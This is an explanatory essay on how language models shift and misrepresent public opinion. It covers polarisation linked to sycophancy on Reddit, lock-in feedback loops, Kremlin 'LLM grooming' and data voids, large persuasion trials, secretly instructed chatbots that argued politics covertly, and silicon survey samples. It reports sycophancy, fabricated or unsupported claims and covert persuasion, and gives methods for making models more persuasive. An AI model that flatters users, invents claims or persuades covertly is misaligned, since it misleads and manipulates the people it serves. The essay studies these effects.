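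Uniform models don't necessarily produce uniform opinions, however. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) found that political comments moved further apart after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers studied 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months before and after the release and the same six months a year earlier, to account for seasonal patterns. They scored each comment by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans.

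Liberal and conservative users' comments each moved further toward their own side. The change was only about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, so most comments must score close to the middle. The shift was about four times larger among people who seldom commented, and their comments also started to look more machine-written. Hostility fell slightly over the same period.

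Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever text they are given. Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to side with the post they were answering, which made them more partisan when the writer was replying to an ally and more moderate when replying to an opponent. The first effect was stronger. If this explanation is right, a model can entrench opposing views at the same time by helping each group repeat what it already thinks.

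The explanation is less secure than the trend itself, because the researchers had to guess which comments involved AI. They classed a comment as involving AI if it was among the 30% that a 2019 OpenAI detector rated least likely to be human. That detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, even though three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed, so it must have misjudged many comments. The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on the detector, and the researchers found no similar polarisation when they tried other starting dates, including the 2022 midterm elections. But the study measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believed.

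### A toy model of convergence

As a toy example, suppose opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 100, a language model's opinion is fixed at 70, and each round of use moves every user 2% of the way towards it. Someone at 20 moves to 21 in the first round, and someone at 90 moves to 89.6.

After each round, the gap between any two users is 98% of what it was. Variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, depends on the squares of such gaps. It therefore falls to 0.98², or about 96%, of its previous value. After 50 rounds, the share that remains is:

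0.98^(2 × 50) = 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The variance has fallen to about 13% of its starting value. A population that began with an average opinion of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 would end with an average of about 63 and a standard deviation of about 7.

The formula doesn't include the model's own opinion, so a model fixed at 50 would reduce the variance just as quickly, although the average wouldn't move. The same is true of a model that its developer retrained after every round to match the average user. This convergence comes from everyone listening to the same source, so removing the model's slant wouldn't stop it.

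The 13% figure assumes that the effect of each round never wears off, that everyone uses models with the same opinion, and that nothing else influences people. These assumptions are unproven, and changing any one of them changes the result substantially. The figures below are as hypothetical as the original 2%.

| Change to the toy model | Variance left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| After each round, people drift 10% of the way back to their original opinion | 72% |
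| Half the users have a model at 30 and the other half a model at 70 | 54% |
| Other influences add new variety each round, equal to 2% of the starting variance | 57% |

With the 10% drift, opinions almost completely stop converging, and further rounds make no real difference. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly the assistant's effect wears off, which neither autocomplete study measured. A single session with a strongly biased assistant can shift people's opinions by more than 2% for a few minutes, but only the lasting part of that shift counts in the toy model.

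With two models, the population splits into two groups about 25 points apart. Real models fall between this case and the single-model one. Different companies' models give similar answers to simple questions, but Grok's changes in 2025 show that a company can give its chatbot different politics from the rest. If a model mostly agrees with each user, as the Reddit study suggests, people may have no common opinion to converge on.

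### The lock-in hypothesis

In the toy model, the language model does not learn from its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it does. The paper hypothesizes that feedback between people and AI will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs, which then become hard to change even with good evidence.

In one mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking new measurements, which contain random errors. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the AI's announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs and passes the overconfidence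 on to everyone else.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on the number of users (N − 1, if N includes the AI), the weight λ₁ that the AI gives to each user's belief, and the weight λ₂ that each user gives to the AI's. Confidence that passes from the AI to a user shrinks or grows by a factor of λ₂, and on the way back by a factor of λ₁. Since it comes back from every user at once, one round trip multiplies it by:

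(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled confidence and everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The group then becomes certain of a wrong answer, which depends on the errors in its early measurements. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the number past 1.

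This threshold seems easy to cross because it is based on the assumption that the AI adds up its users' beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If the AI averaged them instead, each of 100 users would have a weight of 1/100, and lock-in would happen only if λ₂ were greater than 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and any knowledge AI gains independently of people would work against lock-in.

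Next, they simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from Reddit. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions and was played by the same model. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

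The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over one year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers also checked whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if newer versions feed recent human opinion back to people. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out a change in who used the site. All six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant.

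The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version can also change what people use a chatbot for without affecting their opinions. Testing the whole loop would require showing that users' opinions had moved towards a model's, that this change had entered the training data, and that it had moved the next model further in the same direction. AI companies are best placed to do this because they have both the conversations and the training data.

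Machine-written text can also return to users through search, without any retraining. Mowafak Allaham put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, about 16% of the sources they cited appeared to be AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily slanted or wrong, and detectors make mistakes, as the Reddit study shows. But if a chatbot's answer matches a web page, a reader may take the match as independent confirmation even though a language model wrote both.

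### Text planted for models to find

All of this can happen without anyone planning it, but an operator can also publish text in the hope that language models will absorb it, a tactic known as LLM (large language model) grooming. The best-known example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The network had more than 190 websites in several languages and published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM*.

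The sites only republish material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. This is an inference about the operator's motives, but it would explain why the network publishes so much recycled text.

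In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Many people took this as proof that the grooming had worked.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's findings. They argued that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

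Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions on subjects that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had written about, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers therefore attributed the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds the Pravda sites because there is little else to find. If the network had influenced the models more generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

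Of the 34 chatbot answers that cited Pravda sites, four used them to support a false claim. Most of the others cast doubt on the claim or linked it to known disinformation campaigns, but about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Readers could conclude that the facts were in dispute when there was no credible evidence for the claim.

Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, since an operator who wants to influence chatbots will do best on subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes LLM grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids, and an article in Lawfare makes a similar connection. An operator can even create a void by inventing an event, because no reliable outlet will have reported on something that didn't happen. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* accepts that some voids may be artificial.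 Its more important finding is that people are unlikely to encounter these claims unless they ask about them in unusual detail.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Later audits produced different numbers, largely because their questions differed. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without mentioning their source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims about 70% of the time.

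| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of widely debunked and obscure Kremlin-linked claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen because reliable sources hardly cover them | About 70% |

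We can't average these percentages or read them as a trend. The 70% suggests that data voids are a serious weakness, even in recent models, but it doesn't measure how often people ask about such subjects. The 5% comes from only 13 questions, so a few different choices could have changed it considerably.

A larger study published in December 2026 supports the less alarming view. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. This held even for questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and more strongly for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's version, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they tested too few models and questions.

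A low average can hide a problem for some users. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for *LLM grooming, measured*. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Russian-speaking voters were clearly getting information from different outlets, though citing a source isn't the same as endorsing it. The share didn't rise as the election approached, so the assistants' usual way of selecting sources is a more likely cause than a campaign timed for the vote.

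Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots find when they search the web. It doesn't show whether the Pravda network has changed the models themselves through their training data, which is the more lasting effect people fear. Such a change is possible in principle, since Waight and colleagues shifted a small model's answers by training it on a few thousand Chinese state-media articles. But nobody has published a similar test with Pravda articles or traced a commercial model's answers to them.

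A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site as soon as the company learns about it, and GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Removing something a model has already learned is much harder, so the developers of *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network's domains before training. Neither method catches copies on other websites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-media text.

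## How generated claims are made to look factual

A language model writes equally polished prose whether a claim comes from good evidence, a planted article or nothing at all. Suppose a resident asks about closing the main street to cars, and the model answers, "Closures like this cut shop takings by 14.3%, according to a council report." Readers tend to trust a fluent, confident sentence with a precise figure and a source, but a model can produce all of these without anyone having measured the shops' takings.

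### Fluent and confident prose

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they can read it. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read on a white background. They judged the easiest-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict.

Good writing takes a person effort and often knowledge of the subject, so it used to be weak evidence of reliability. It is even weaker evidence when a model wrote the text, because the model learned fluency from next-word prediction and still writes fluently when its facts are wrong. Fluent AI text can persuade readers, but not unusually well. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which messages from language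 models changed readers' views on policies such as a carbon tax. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour about equally.

The evidence on whether confident wording persuades people is mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people compete to change others' opinions by text chat. The models won, even against champion debaters. They used fewer emphatic words than the people did but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their lead. An earlier experiment had linked emphatic words to a model's advantage over human persuaders, so tone may matter in some settings. A company can use post-training or a system prompt to make a model sound more confident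 without making it more accurate.

### Precise figures and familiar formats

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed in 2014 that people take numerical precision as a sign of a speaker's confidence. Inventing a precise figure should be risky, since "14.3%" is easier to disprove than "a lot", but that risk only deters people who expect someone to check.

A correct figure can be used to support a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. To argue that Kamala Harris was "a compelling choice", one chatbot cited a Pew survey in which 46% of respondents thought a woman president would handle education better, and 45% thought the same about healthcare. The AI fact-checker scored this passage 100 out of 100. But fewer than half of the respondents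 held either view, and their answers were about women presidents in general, not Harris.

The format of a news report can make text believable too. In 2022, Kreps, McCain and Brundage published tests in which readers largely couldn't tell news stories written by GPT-2 from human-written ones. Reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy, though, so a believable story isn't necessarily persuasive. News reports and encyclopedia entries deserve trust when reporters, editors or volunteers have checked them. A model can copy the headline, neutral tone and section headings without any of that checking.

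### Citations in AI search answers

Citations are more useful than the other features because readers can follow them, but many readers are reassured without doing so. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, published in 2025, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even if the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the audit that found AI-generated pages among chatbots' sources, reviews earlier studies that found fabricated links and inaccurate citations. Those studies also found that AI search engines answered questions they should have declined because they couldn't answer them accurately. Some answered without searching the web, relying on what the model had learned in training.

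More often, the page exists but doesn't support the claim. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the engines' answers. Newer figures look better. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 individual claims that year and classed about 11% as insufficiently supported.

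The two results aren't directly comparable, because a sentence can contain several claims and fails the 2023 test if any of them lacks support. If 11% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, a sentence with three claims has a 30% chance of including at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89³). Search engines have therefore probably improved, but by less than comparing 48.5% with 11% suggests. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the 11% depends on how well the researchers could retrieve and judge the cited pages.

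A supporting page can itself be unreliable. Vykopal and colleagues, whose results also appear in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, found that between 71.4% and 86.3% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Some links can't be assessed. *Synthetic Sources?* reports that 27.1% of the cited links couldn't be collected because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or contained something other than text.

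A good citation shows that at least one page backs the claim, but not that most pages agree. It also doesn't show that the model based its answer on that page, since the displayed links aren't a complete record of what the software retrieved (*From Prompt to Recommendation*, 2026). *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that audits of citation quality haven't examined whether repeating a question brings up the same sources.

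### The largest persuasion trials

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest tests of whether language models' answers change people's minds, rather than whether people trust those answers. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Persuasion was measured as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

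A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

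The *Science* experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |

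The reward model was a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need access to the largest models. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already post-trained. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

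Instructions mattered too. Models told only to "be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Personalisation helped only a little, even when models knew people's age, politics and reasons for their opinions. This is some reassurance about secret psychological profiling, but it also means that an operator can persuade people without it.

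The most persuasive models generally made the most checkable factual claims per conversation, a measure called information density. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of opinion change. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not how much of any one person's change of mind was due to facts.

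To check accuracy, the team had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. OpenAI's newer post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive but also lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

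### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on candidate preference, which people may hold to more firmly. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. The experiments included 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before Canada's 2025 election and 2,118 before Poland's. In the United States, the conversation took about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

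On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The gap was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland. These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so each chatbot's effect would be about half as large if both were equally persuasive. They aren't directly comparable with the UK results, which used a control group. About a third of the American effect remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

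In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted version. However, the instructions also banned "rationality", counterevidence and critical thinking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing facts from the effect of removing reasoned argument. Withholding personal information from the chatbot made no clear difference in Poland.

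In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made less accurate claims. The gap was largest in the United States, at 22.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers found a similar gap when they tried 12 other models. An AI system gave these accuracy scores, so the researchers had a balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans review 80 of them. On average, the group agreed with each one. But some low scores reflected selective argument rather than plain falsehood. A passage crediting Trump's tax reforms with economic growth scored 25 partly because it ignored growth that had begun under Obama.

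### Why more claims persuade even when some are false

Since the most persuasive models were often the least accurate, it would be easy to conclude that lies work better than the truth. The *Science* team's estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training suggests another explanation. The table multiplies the number of claims by the share that the checker rated accurate or inaccurate:

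| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |

People in the most persuasive conditions read about six more inaccurate claims than average, but also about 11 more accurate ones, so either kind could have changed their minds. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the inaccurate ones added to persuasion.

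The researchers also told one large model to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasiveness fell by a small amount that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because such a small rise changes very few claims per conversation. But the Canadian results were similar, as the chatbots told to avoid facts were both less accurate and less persuasive. A comment published by Science Media Centre Spain stresses that neither paper claims inaccurate information is more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing facts for one side runs out of good ones.

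The 2026 experiments with debaters offer more evidence that quantity matters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

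The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. The limits on length and speed may also have had other effects, such as giving people time to think of objections.

Several things could explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Under all three, a false claim works as well as a true one if the reader can't tell the difference, and participants mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether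 people thought that persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Participants had little chance to check, because a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, which left about 23 seconds to read, judge and answer each one.

### Outside a paid study

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues, in the preprint of the *Science* study, call voluntary attention perhaps the most important constraint, since few people may choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

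The best test of this so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

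Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points. The hidden effect is also much smaller than the 0.2 standard deviations in the 2023 co-writing experiment, where participants had to write about the topic.

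One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the full explanation, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions. The passages about basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also had time to wear off. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

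Participants exposed to hidden persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would probably have more effect, but more users would notice. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates. In the paper's experiment, ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views after some participants had received information suggesting that it was politically biased.

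The field result may not apply to every campaign. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views, so they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they used only a restrained system prompt, whereas a company could also post-train its model to persuade. They also note that a chatbot has the best opportunities to persuade users who raise politics themselves. Such conversations are uncommon. Anthropic found that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

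Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them, whereas each of Lin and colleagues' participants talked to only one chatbot. Chatbots are also not always more persuasive than what campaigns already use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, in which a chatbot and a video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive.

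The effects also fade. In a follow-up five to ten months after the debater experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the AI's effect remained, which suggests that participants hadn't merely given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But a campaign that needs a large shift on election day would have to reach people shortly beforehand, or repeatedly.

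A changed survey answer may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by giving 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions or donate money. AI persuaded people to act, but Hackenburg and colleagues, summarising that work, note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. Conversations packed with information changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

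## How models misstate what a population thinks

Language models can produce claims about public opinion in several ways without anyone running a survey. A chatbot can answer that "most people think" something. A model can play hundreds of survey respondents, whose answers make up a silicon sample. Several copies of a model can play the members of a discussion group. A model can also summarise opinions that real people have submitted.

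### Plain answers

Without a web search, a chatbot's claim about what most people think reflects only what is common in its training text. A chatbot that searches can quote a poll, which is an improvement if the poll is real.

In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data about the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good was already monitoring how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 races. According to its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), 869 of the answers, across 15 races, quoted a Wedgewood poll. That is about 0.6% of the nearly 152,000 answers collected, though many of the others presumably had nothing to do with polls. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

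Most answers cited sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, and none cited Wedgewood's own website. Major aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had also included the fake figures, so the chatbots were repeating a mistake that people had made first. Copilot repeated the figures in 298 answers and Gemini in only 13, so the services differ in which polls they use or how readily they quote polls.

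### Silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) introduced silicon samples, a method described in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025). Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, giving each person's race, gender, age, ideology and party. They gave each description to GPT-3, which predicted that person's answers, such as their vote for president. The predictions reproduced broad patterns in the real survey.

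Simulated surveys are attractive because they are fast and cheap. In 2024, Semafor's *AI startup Aaru uses chatbots instead of humans for political polls* reported that a typical poll by Aaru, a company that sells simulated surveys, used about 5,000 AI respondents, took 30 to 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people. At that price, a researcher could try twenty versions of a question before paying for any interviews.

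Matching broad patterns is a fairly easy test, however. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's average answers could resemble the ANES averages even though its individual answers varied too little from one simulated person to the next. The model also often got the links between people's characteristics and their opinions wrong, sometimes reversing them.

### Groups that look unanimous

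Li, Li and Qiu looked more closely at the missing variety. Their data from the 2020 ANES contained 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. They told GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer two of the survey's questions, one on abortion law and one on unauthorised immigrants, as a person with each combination. They measured the spread of a model's answers from the probability it gave to each option, which avoided asking the same question hundreds of times.

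They then counted the groups in which a single answer took more than 95%:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% of groups | 30% of groups |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Nearly 100% |

On abortion, the smallest Llama's answers were no more uniform than people's by this measure (30%), but it was also the least accurate model on that question.

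The figures for people are probably too high because many of the groups are small. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, and in a group of 16, one dissenter brings the leading answer below 95%. Many groups must be smaller than that, and two or three people will often agree by chance. In a larger survey, fewer groups of people would look unanimous, so the gap between people and GPT-4 is probably wider than the table shows.

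GPT-4's majority on abortion also depended on how much detail the researchers gave it. When the descriptions included only sex, race and education, or nothing at all, its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which half of the real respondents chose. When the descriptions also included religion, the most common answer across all the groups combined was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% of the real respondents chose. This can't happen in a real survey, because the same people's answers add up to the same total however an analyst divides them. A researcher using a silicon sample could get either majority by choosing how much detail to include.

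The study covered only two questions, both American, and tested models that are now old. But the inconsistency matters even if newer models are more accurate, because a user who sees only the percentage can't tell that a different description would have changed it.

### How a reasonable total can hide a false picture

Suppose a town has ten groups of equal size. In six of them, 60% of people favour closing the main street to cars, and in the other four, 60% oppose it. A model correctly identifies the majority view in every group but estimates each majority at 95% instead of 60%.

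| | Real opinion | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Support in each of the six groups | 60% | 95% |
| Support in each of the other four | 40% | 5% |
| Gap between the two kinds of group | 20 points | 90 points |
| Support in the whole town | 52% | 59% |

Weighting the groups by size gives the totals: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, and 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59. The seven-point error turns a narrow majority into a comfortable one, but not many people would find it absurd. The errors within the groups are much larger, at 35 points each, and they make neighbours who disagree mildly seem to belong to two camps with almost nobody in between.

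With five groups on each side, the errors would cancel and the model's total would be exactly right, at 50%, so anyone who checked only the total would miss the errors.

The same fault can also erase differences between groups. If the model assigned all ten groups the same majority, it would report 95% support in each and no gap between them. Something like this probably happened with the immigration question. Li, Li and Qiu scored each model by the chance that its answer would match that of a random member of the group. All four models scored 0.55 when the groups were weighted by size. A program that chose citizenship for immigrants who meet certain requirements for every group would score about the same, since 55% of respondents chose that answer.

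This may help explain why other studies find errors in both directions. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group. The models were least accurate about disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes or less education, whom ordinary surveys may also struggle to reach.

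The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated respondents that each stand in for a particular person. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for groups including Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

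### Why a model might favour the majority answer

One possible cause is that training rewards a model for guessing right. Li, Li and Qiu call this the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis. Suppose a share p of a group holds the majority view, and the model gives that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member is:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If 60% of people hold one of two views and a model gives each view in proportion to its support, the model matches a randomly chosen person's answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the majority view, it matches 60% of the time. Whenever more than half of people hold one view, giving that view more often raises the match rate, so the highest-scoring model never gives the minority view. It would leave out the minority view even if its training text represented everyone fairly.

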